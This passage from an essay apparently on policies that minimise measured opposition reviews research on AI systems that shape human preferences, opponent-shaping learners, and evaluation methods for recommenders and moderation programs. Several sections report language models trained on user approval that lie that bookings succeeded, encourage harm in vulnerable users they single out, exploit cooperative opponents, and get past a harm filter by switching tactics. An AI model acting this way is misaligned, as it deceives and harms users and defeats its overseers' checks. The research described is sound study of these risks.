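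Context swapping would also bring back the original problem. An officer who moves to a new district every month has no reason to manipulate the residents, but also no reason to avoid angering them, much like the American officers on short tours in Vietnam.

### When a system can change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that rewards depend on a person's state of mind, which the AI system can change. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that, so its total becomes positive at the third step. A system that scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment will therefore make him a conspiracy theorist if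 it plans far enough ahead.

Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version for problems where the change is permanent. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

A short horizon would protect Bob, but it encourages other kinds of influence. Readers click on a misleading headline at once and trust the site less afterwards, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose the headline, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it. A system trained to avoid opposition could manipulate people in either way. A longer horizon would discourage a lie that calms a crowd today and causes a riot when it comes out. But it would encourage years of propaganda that leave people content, just as it would encourage Bob's conversion. Carroll and colleagues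 conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

### Shaping how an opponent learns

A far-sighted policy can also influence how its opponents learn. Researchers call this opponent shaping. The first well-known method is LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the world. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' policies, it looks for the θ₁ that maximises its own expected reward, V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner maximises

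V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the small change that the other player will make to increase its own reward. That change depends on θ₁, so the LOLA learner can choose a policy that leads the other player to learn something useful to it.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −3. Two ordinary learners nearly always ended up defecting and averaged −1.98. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and in 81% of cases they learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When a LOLA learner played an ordinary one, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners playing each other, but the LOLA learner gained more.

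LOLA works best when the learner is given the other player's exact policy. In a game where a player gains 1 point for taking the other's coin and the other loses 2, LOLA learners kept to their own coins about 80% of the time when given the policy, and about 60% when they had to infer it from behaviour. LOLA also assumes that the other player isn't trying to shape the learner in return, an assumption *COLA* (2022) describes as "arrogant". It doesn't hold for protesters and insurgents, who do try to change how governments behave.

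*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) showed that language models can learn to shape each other's learning without seeing the other player's policy. Both players were copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B. The ordinary player learned after every 20-round game, while the shaper learned only after five games, so its training rewarded moves that changed what the other player learned in between. The table gives average points per round after training.

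| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Player facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken, where both lose badly if neither gives way | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt, where the best result requires both to take a risk | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
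| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The same algorithm produced the exploitation in the first three games and the cooperation in the last two, with only the rewards changed. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the other player could have guaranteed itself 1 point per round by always defecting. It got a tenth of that because it had learned to keep cooperating while the shaper defected almost every time. During training, the shaper had cooperated just often enough to keep the other player cooperating, then gradually stopped. A count of the other player's defections would have shown hardly any opposition.

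Designers can also use shaping for public benefit. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method, Advantage Alignment, to simulated companies that could each spend money on limiting climate change. Total wealth was higher than with ordinary training. The researchers first had to make this spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise selfish companies did about as well as cooperative ones.

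These experiments used simple games and simulated players who could not leave, share information with each other or hold a grudge. They show that a learner can discover how to exploit other players through trial and error, but they are weak evidence of how well this would work on people.

### Models that manipulate people for approval

More direct evidence comes from language models trained to win people's approval, a goal close to avoiding opposition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users.

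In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the booking system returned an error when the model tried to book a ticket. Users tended to disapprove when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about problems such as drug use, and some approved of answers that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves. It encouraged their behaviour while giving everyone else suitable advice.

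These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Short-sighted training did not protect against manipulation because approval came immediately and any harm would have come after the reward. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to show whether longer horizons would make manipulation worse.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two models to compete for audiences, using whichever of two messages a simulated audience preferred. The gains in persuasion were larger than the increase in lying. After one kind of training, the share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. In sales, the second model's win rate against its untrained version rose by 5.9 percentage points, while the share of pitches with misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Even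 if every additional misleading pitch won a sale, that would explain only about 0.3 points of the gain. The rest came from something the misrepresentation test did not detect, possibly better writing or subtler pressure. Real people also chose this model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or make personal decisions for them. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a risk of severely distorting beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. Training on approval alone would therefore push a model towards such answers, though the approval doesn't prove manipulation, since users may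 sometimes want to hand over a decision. A model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not reliably discourage such answers either.

Pleasing the user can also create opposition elsewhere. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who used a flattering version trusted it more and were more likely to return, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person less often. A reward based on users' opinions would rate this chatbot a success without measuring the effect on the other person.

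### Yielding to threats

A policy could also avoid opposition by giving in to it. Suppose a haulier gains 5 from an exemption from searches and loses 1 by threatening to block the road. If the customs post yields to more than one threat in five, a haulier gains on average by making one, even with no grievance. A short-sighted policy would yield often because each concession ends the current threat. More hauliers would then make threats, and recorded opposition would rise despite the concessions.

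In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied something similar, though their agents grab more than their share instead of making threats. In each round, two language models exchange messages and divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them as to the other. Both do best in the long run if the one that values the coins more takes them all. The table shows what an opponent earned per round against two kinds of agent.

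| Agent | Opponent cooperates | Opponent grabs | Agent's own score against a grabber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise both players' total | 49.9 | 50.6 | 17.5 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 37.1 | 30.0 | 26.2 |

An opponent loses nothing by exploiting the first agent, which cooperates regardless. The second agent stops cooperating with opponents who act greedily and resumes when they behave better, so opponents earn more by cooperating. New models that Piche and colleagues trained to do as well as possible against the second agent learned to cooperate. The method isn't fully reliable, since two of its eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour.

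Reciprocity is riskier outside such games. After every round of a game, each model sees exactly what the other did, but a real official may mistake an angry complaint for a threat and punish an honest person. Even when both players use tit-for-tat, a single mistaken defection starts an endless cycle of alternating punishment. In a conflict, each punishment might also lead more people to join the other side.

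The customs post could avoid much of this by compensating drivers for harm instead of for opposition. If it pays every driver whose cargo it spoils, whether or not they complain, drivers gain nothing by making threats. Some drivers will fake damage, but officers can inspect a lorryload of fruit more easily than they can judge whether a threat is sincere. This would not help with people who want something other than compensation, such as the removal of the customs post.

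### Which influence to allow

One proposal is to restrict the means a policy may use, for example by allowing explanation and compensation but forbidding lies and threats. Designers would then have to check how the policy achieved its results as well as what it achieved. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates the two in experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries, measuring both how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people change their beliefs or behaviour.

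The objection is that whichever techniques are forbidden, a system can learn others in training. Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter out training conversations it classified as harmful. Their booking assistant stopped lying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the second model often didn't classify as harmful. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data.

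Another proposal is to judge influence by what people would endorse if they were fully informed and free of bias. This would rule out blaming the lorries' refrigeration, since no driver who knew the truth would approve. But someone has to decide what a fully informed person would want, and a government at war would be tempted to decide that such a person would support it. Carroll and colleagues add that satisfying a chosen set of preferences can destroy them. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and keeps him in that life even after he comes to hate it.

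They suggest a stricter test that avoids choosing among a person's possible preferences. A policy passes only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they could come to have. Bob's conversion fails, because Bob as he is now would object. But doing nothing is often the only policy that passes. When the test covers a whole population, one committed opponent could block any policy. It's also unclear what "doing nothing" would mean for an army that already occupies a town.

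A designer could instead require the policy to leave people's attitudes as they would have been without it. That would forbid manipulation, but also any apology that made someone less hostile. Krueger and colleagues would rather remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences than reward it for preserving them, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments.

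Finally, the independent group that measures opposition could keep the policy from knowing whom it surveys. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about paid raters, whom a model can't target individually because it usually knows nothing about them. The model can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. The group could also promise anonymity, so that intimidation would hide less hostility. Neither step would help against concealment, because drivers who believe the lie about the refrigeration will honestly report that they aren't angry.

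Keeping the survey out of the reward wouldn't fully solve this either. If officials used the results to decide which policies to keep, they would still be selecting for low reported opposition, just as population-based training selected for cooperation among agents with a γ of 0. They could first use the survey to investigate why opposition had fallen, but that takes longer than comparing scores, and someone would have to be willing to reject a policy that appeared to be working.

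## How should such a policy be tested?

A policy can look successful because the test left out the opponents it created. The easiest test is to replay a log of past decisions. An engineer keeps the cases where the old policy did what the new one would have done and averages the results. If the old policy acted partly at random, the engineer can give extra weight to the cases where it took a rare action.

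Suppose the imaginary customs post searched one refrigerated lorry in ten at random last year, and a new policy would search them all. A replay counts each of last year's searches ten times. This correctly estimates how many smugglers the new policy would catch if drivers behaved as they did last year. But those drivers expected an hour-long search on only one trip in ten. If they are searched on every trip, smugglers will switch to other lorries and some honest drivers may turn against the post. A bigger log wouldn't help, because every driver in it was responding to the old policy.

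A randomised trial can have the same fault. Munro (2022), in *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, describes a shop that wants to send coupons only to people who would not otherwise buy. If the shop tests coupons by handing them out at random, customers have no reason to change how they browse. Once the shop starts sending coupons to hesitant browsers, keen buyers will start to hesitate too. The trial measures the effect of a coupon, but not of the rule for giving coupons out. Munro proposes trying a series of rules and using each result to choose the next. This method assumes customers respond only to the current rule, so it would work badly if they remembered how an earlier one had treated them.

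### The Weixin experiment

Weixin Channels is a short-video service inside China's largest messaging app. Creators pay to promote their videos, and an algorithm picks one promoted video each time a viewer reaches a promotional slot. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, tested a new version of this algorithm on about a million videos from 27 May to 3 June 2024.

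They randomly divided viewers and creators into three equal markets and showed viewers promoted videos only from creators in their own market. In the first market they ran a standard trial, in which the new algorithm scored half the creators' videos and the old one scored the rest. The second market used only the new algorithm and the third only the old one. Comparing the second and third markets gives a benchmark for full deployment, because videos scored by different algorithms never compete in either market.

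The team tracked three yes-or-no measures of viewer engagement, whose definitions are confidential.

| Measure | Standard trial | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant gain | No significant effect |
| 2 | Significant gain | Significant loss |
| 3 | Gain | Gain |

On the second measure, the standard trial would have led the company to adopt the worse algorithm. One reason is that the new algorithm's videos took viewers from the others, getting 56% of the showings although they were only half of the videos. Suppose the new algorithm matches videos to viewers slightly worse, so that 9% of its showings lead to a like instead of 10%. Out of 100 showings, its videos get 56 showings and 5.04 likes, while the old algorithm's get 44 showings and 4.4 likes. The new algorithm would appear to produce about 15% more likes, but if it scored every video, likes would fall by 10%.

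Counting likes per showing would solve the problem in this example, but it did not on Weixin, because the new algorithm also showed its videos to different people. The two audiences differed by 7 to 9% on four traits that predict engagement.

Zhan and colleagues then got the right answer from the standard trial by modelling how the algorithm chooses among the 15 or so videos that compete for a slot, and calculating what would happen if all of them were under the same version. The results were close to the benchmark on all three measures. Chance puts all 15 videos under the same version in only about one slot in 16,000, so the simpler method of using only those slots would discard almost all the data.

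The benchmark has limits too. Each market had only a third of the usual viewers and creators, and the effect may depend on a market's size. Sealing off markets is expensive and gives viewers a poorer choice of videos. Eight days is too short for creators to change what they make, let alone to organise against the platform. The bias in this experiment came from competition for viewers, which begins at once, while creators' resentment could take months to bias a trial.

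### A new policy in the old policy's world

In most trials, a few people get the new policy and everyone else stays under the old one. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting error as

bias = effect measured when a share ρ of people get the new policy − effect when everyone gets it

Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, describe a new thumbnail format that made no significant difference in two trials, although analyses after each launch found an improvement. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails once the format was widespread. Changes to ranking algorithms also did better after launch than in trials. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and something else may have changed around the time of the launches.

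They expect the bias usually to favour the old policy, because a new one can't show its full benefits until people adjust to it. For policies that create adversaries, the bias could easily favour the new one. Suppose a stricter fraud filter prevents 2 frauds per 1,000 customers it covers. It also angers people, and the anger spreads through the whole town. This adds 5 frauds per 1,000 customers if the filter covers everyone, and proportionally fewer if it covers only some.

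| Share covered | Change among covered customers | Change among the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| 50% | +0.5 | +2.5 | −2 |
| 100% | +3 | – | – |

In any trial within the town, the filter would appear to prevent 2 frauds per 1,000 customers, yet full deployment adds 3. Zheng and Zhao suggest increasing the share covered in stages, including one at 50%, to see whether the measured effect changes. Here it stays at −2 at every stage. The warning sign is the rise in fraud among customers the filter doesn't cover, from 0.5 to 2.5. But the stages happen at different times, so fraud may have risen for another reason. Covering different shares of customers in different towns at the same time would avoid this problem.

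They also suggest training each version only on data from its own group. Otherwise, both versions learn mostly from people responding to the old policy.

### Effects that outlast the trial

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign that increased the late-night use it was meant to reduce. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers to go to bed. For eight days, it made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. Late-night use in this group was 14.75% higher than among other users, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, although the platform had boosted at most one reminder per user.

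Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had not detected, and that the recommender then chose more appealing videos. The mix of recommendations did change for at least eight weeks, with the share of games up by about 4% and the share of news down by about 1%. Time spent on live streams, which this recommender does not select, stayed the same. But this evidence is indirect. If the explanation is right, the change should be largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the differences between groups of users were too small to distinguish from chance.

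The recommender also learns from all users together, so the campaign may have affected people who were not part of it. That would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect.

A trial that ended with the campaign would have detected the rise but not shown how long it lasted. Switching off a policy may not return people to their earlier state, so a trial has to keep following them after the policy ends.

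### Randomising whole communities

If people affect each other mainly within a town or an online group, a designer can randomise whole towns or groups. Zhan and colleagues could not do this on Weixin without sealing off markets, because viewers and creators are too interconnected to form natural groups. Randomising whole groups captures resentment that spreads between neighbours, but misses effects that spread from one group to another. After the murder of George Floyd, calls per gunshot fell in nearly all American cities, so a trial that compared cities would have found little difference between them, however great the damage.

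Another method, the switchback, applies each policy to a whole market in turn and compares the periods. It assumes that the effects of one period end before the next begins. Suppose the video platform had alternated weeks with and without reminders. Late-night use was about 14% higher in the campaign week and between 4 and 7% higher in the weeks after it. If use had still been 7% higher in the first week without reminders, the comparison would have shown only about half the effect. If resentment builds over months, a weekly switchback could lead evaluators to attribute most of the new opposition to the wrong policy.

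### Small differences between individuals

*Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (Sahoo and Wager, 2022) estimates the effect of a rule on a whole population without changing the rule much for anyone. In its main example, a college with a fixed number of places scores applicants by weighting their test results and grades, and applicants respond to the rule and to last year's cutoff. The college makes small random changes to the weights and cutoff for each applicant, tells them about the changes, and observes how they respond.

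Suppose a slightly higher weight on tests puts an extra 1% of applicants above the cutoff. If the college gave everyone that weight, it would have to raise the cutoff, because it has no extra places. Each point added to the cutoff excludes 4% of applicants, but it also makes some applicants study harder, which brings 2% back. The cutoff would have to rise by 1/(4 − 2), or half a point. The college can then add the effect of that half-point rise to the direct effect of the new weight.

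Sahoo and Wager tested this on simulated applicants based on a survey of 14,915 American students. On three measures of the college's success, their rule scored 5.95, 2.77 and 2.71, compared with 4.02, 2.68 and 1.63 for a rule learned from an ordinary randomised trial.

The method works because applicants affect each other only through the cutoff, which the college can observe, and because they remember only last year's rule. Resentment would violate both assumptions, because it spreads through conversations that can't be summarised in a single number and can last for years. Small differences in treatment also can't reveal a jump in opposition that occurs only after a large change. People who learn that an experiment treated them more harshly than their neighbours may also resent the experiment itself.

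### Thresholds and accidents

Existing records sometimes contain a natural experiment. In Vietnam, the rounding of security scores exposed some hamlets to extra bombing, and in Pakistan, wind grounded drones.

A policy's own thresholds can serve this purpose only if people can't control which side they fall on. Nobody saw the unrounded hamlet scores, but loan applicants who know the cutoff will raise their scores to reach it, so those just above it will include the people most willing to manipulate their scores. A company that wants to use its thresholds this way should store unrounded scores and keep them secret. Even then, as in Vietnam, the comparison would miss any anger that affects both sides equally.

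### Detecting whether a model changes its own data

Engineers often monitor the data reaching a model for changes, which they call drift. Ordinary drift detectors can't tell whether the model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector that can, at least in simulations. It divides cases into bands by one feature and gives every case in a band the same label, even if that label is wrong. After a fixed number of cases, it swaps the labels. If certain cases become more common whenever they receive a particular label, the labels are probably responsible.

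In simulations with 100,000 cases, the detector nearly always found strong effects. It also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs in which the model had no effect, although the test's significance level was set at 1%. It failed completely on credit card fraud data, where only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. New opponents are usually rare too, so the detector would probably miss them. Gower-Winter and colleagues have not tested it on real data in which a model caused the drift.

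The test also has to mislabel some people deliberately. For a fraud filter, that would mean freezing honest customers' accounts, which might create the opposition the test is meant to detect. The test has to be run early, because once a model and its population have settled at a stable point, the data stop changing and there is no drift to detect, even if the policy caused half of the opposition.

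### When the sample agrees and the population doesn't

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wrong a model can be about a population when people react to its predictions. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while everyone else makes them false. For example, a company might test a traffic app in San Francisco, where drivers trust it and do what it predicts. If drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite, the app will fail there despite excellent test results.

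The limit on the error depends mainly on the share of people who change after the model is deployed. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts who will stay unemployed among 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 of them (3%) had changed. If only the sample reacts, the model's error in the population can exceed its error in the sample by up to 0.30, with 95% confidence. On this scale, a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have an error of 0.69. The sample's limited size accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.30, so a larger sample would hardly lower the limit if the same share of people reacted.

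Some of the 1,816 records would surely have changed without any model, so the problem of separating J from C arises here too. When the population also reacts, Rodemann and colleagues estimate its response rate from the sample's. Under their formula, if the rate in this sample were 3.0%, the rate in the population would be at most about 3.1%. But if people react more strongly once a policy covers everyone, a small trial will underestimate the response rate and the guarantee will fail.

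The bounds also imply that the more people a policy changes, the less certain its designer can be of how it will work elsewhere. Retraining on data from people who have already reacted weakens the guarantee further. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the model trained before anyone reacted, and using the later data only to estimate how many people respond.

### Simulated populations

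Before relying on a simulated population, designers should check its predictions against a real response. Zhan and colleagues did this with their model of the Weixin algorithm. Simulating a grievance is much harder than simulating that algorithm, which is the company's own software and whose choices the company records.

Language models can simulate thousands of residents with different jobs and opinions. El and Zou trained a model on such an audience, and real people tended to prefer its sales pitches, which suggests that the simulated audience had something in common with real customers. But preferring a pitch is very different from joining a protest. El and Zou did not compare their simulated people with a measured backlash, and neither did Williams and colleagues or Krueger and colleagues, so there is no good reason yet to trust such a population to forecast recruitment.

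A fair test would be to describe a real policy to the simulated population and see whether the simulation predicts the direction, size and timing of the real response. The sleep reminders would be a hard case because the extra use seems to have come from how the recommender reacted, so a simulation of the viewers alone might predict that they would go to bed. Published cases are also a weak test for a language model that may have read the results in training, so recording the simulation's prediction before a new trial begins would be better.

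### A plan for testing automated moderation

Suppose a social network wants to test a program that removes posts from its discussion groups. Some members whose posts it wrongly removes may start to attack the moderators or help others get around the program.

The network first combines groups that share many members into 120 clusters, so that few people belong to more than one. It then randomly assigns 40 clusters to keep the existing moderation, 40 to use the program for a random half of their members, and 40 to use it for everyone. Each of the two sets of clusters that use the program has its own copy, trained only on that set's data. Because any trial may create opponents who remain after it ends, the network starts with the mildest version worth testing.

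An independent team that doesn't know which moderation was in force reads a random sample of posts as members wrote them, including those the program removed. It records hostile acts, such as threatening moderators or teaching others to evade the program. Respelling a word to get a recipe past a faulty filter is adaptation and does not count as a hostile act. The team also identifies in advance which members had committed no hostile acts in the previous six months. The results might look like this.

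| Per 1,000 members | Existing moderation | Program for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Hostile members who stop | 20 | 50 |
| Other members who become hostile | 27 | 45 |
| Hostile at the end | 107 | 95 |

In the stock equation, J is 27, the program's extra removals X are 30, and C is 45 − 27 = 18. The program leaves fewer hostile members than the existing moderation does, but it also recruits new ones, and a final count of hostile members would show only the improvement. The network should still worry about the recruits because the members who are easiest to deter may soon run out.

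The clusters with half coverage show whether resentment spreads. Among members who were not hostile before, 3% become hostile under the existing moderation and 5% under full coverage. With half coverage, 4.2% of covered members and 3.8% of the rest might become hostile. An ordinary trial inside these clusters would find only the gap of 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, a fifth of the 2-point effect of full coverage. The rise from 3% to 3.8% among uncovered members would be strong evidence that the program makes people hostile even when it does not directly affect them. Members of fully covered clusters who never had a post removed would be a worse comparison group, because they may be calmer people. The team should also survey members who leave, and look for the same disputes on rival sites.

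A rise in removals or a change in complaints would not show whether recruitment is occurring. Removals might rise because the program is catching more, and complaints might rise because members have learned how to complain or fall because they have given up.

The program should run for a year, with six months of follow-up. In Afghanistan, attacks rose most about 14 weeks after troops harmed civilians, and the sleep reminders still had an effect after eight weeks. Nobody knows whether anger about moderation builds faster or more slowly, so these lengths are guesses that the first trial should help correct.

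The network should decide in advance when to stop the trial. It could check after 8, 16 and 26 weeks, and stop if significantly more members have become hostile under full coverage, using a 10% significance level instead of the usual 5%. With three checks, a harmless program could trigger a false alarm up to 30% of the time. This high rate is acceptable because delaying a useful program is less harmful than missing a real rise in hostility, which may leave permanent opponents. Credible threats of violence linked to the program should stop the trial at once. Good early results should not end it, because removals show up immediately and recruits come later. Follow-up should continue even if the trial stops early.

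Even this trial could miss a large number of new opponents. Suppose the share of members who become hostile varies between clusters with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Comparing 40 clusters with 40 others would then detect a true difference of 1.25 points four times in five. It would miss a difference of half a point just as often, although on a network with ten million members that would be about 45,000 new opponents. Reading more posts in each cluster would not help much, since most of the variation is between clusters.
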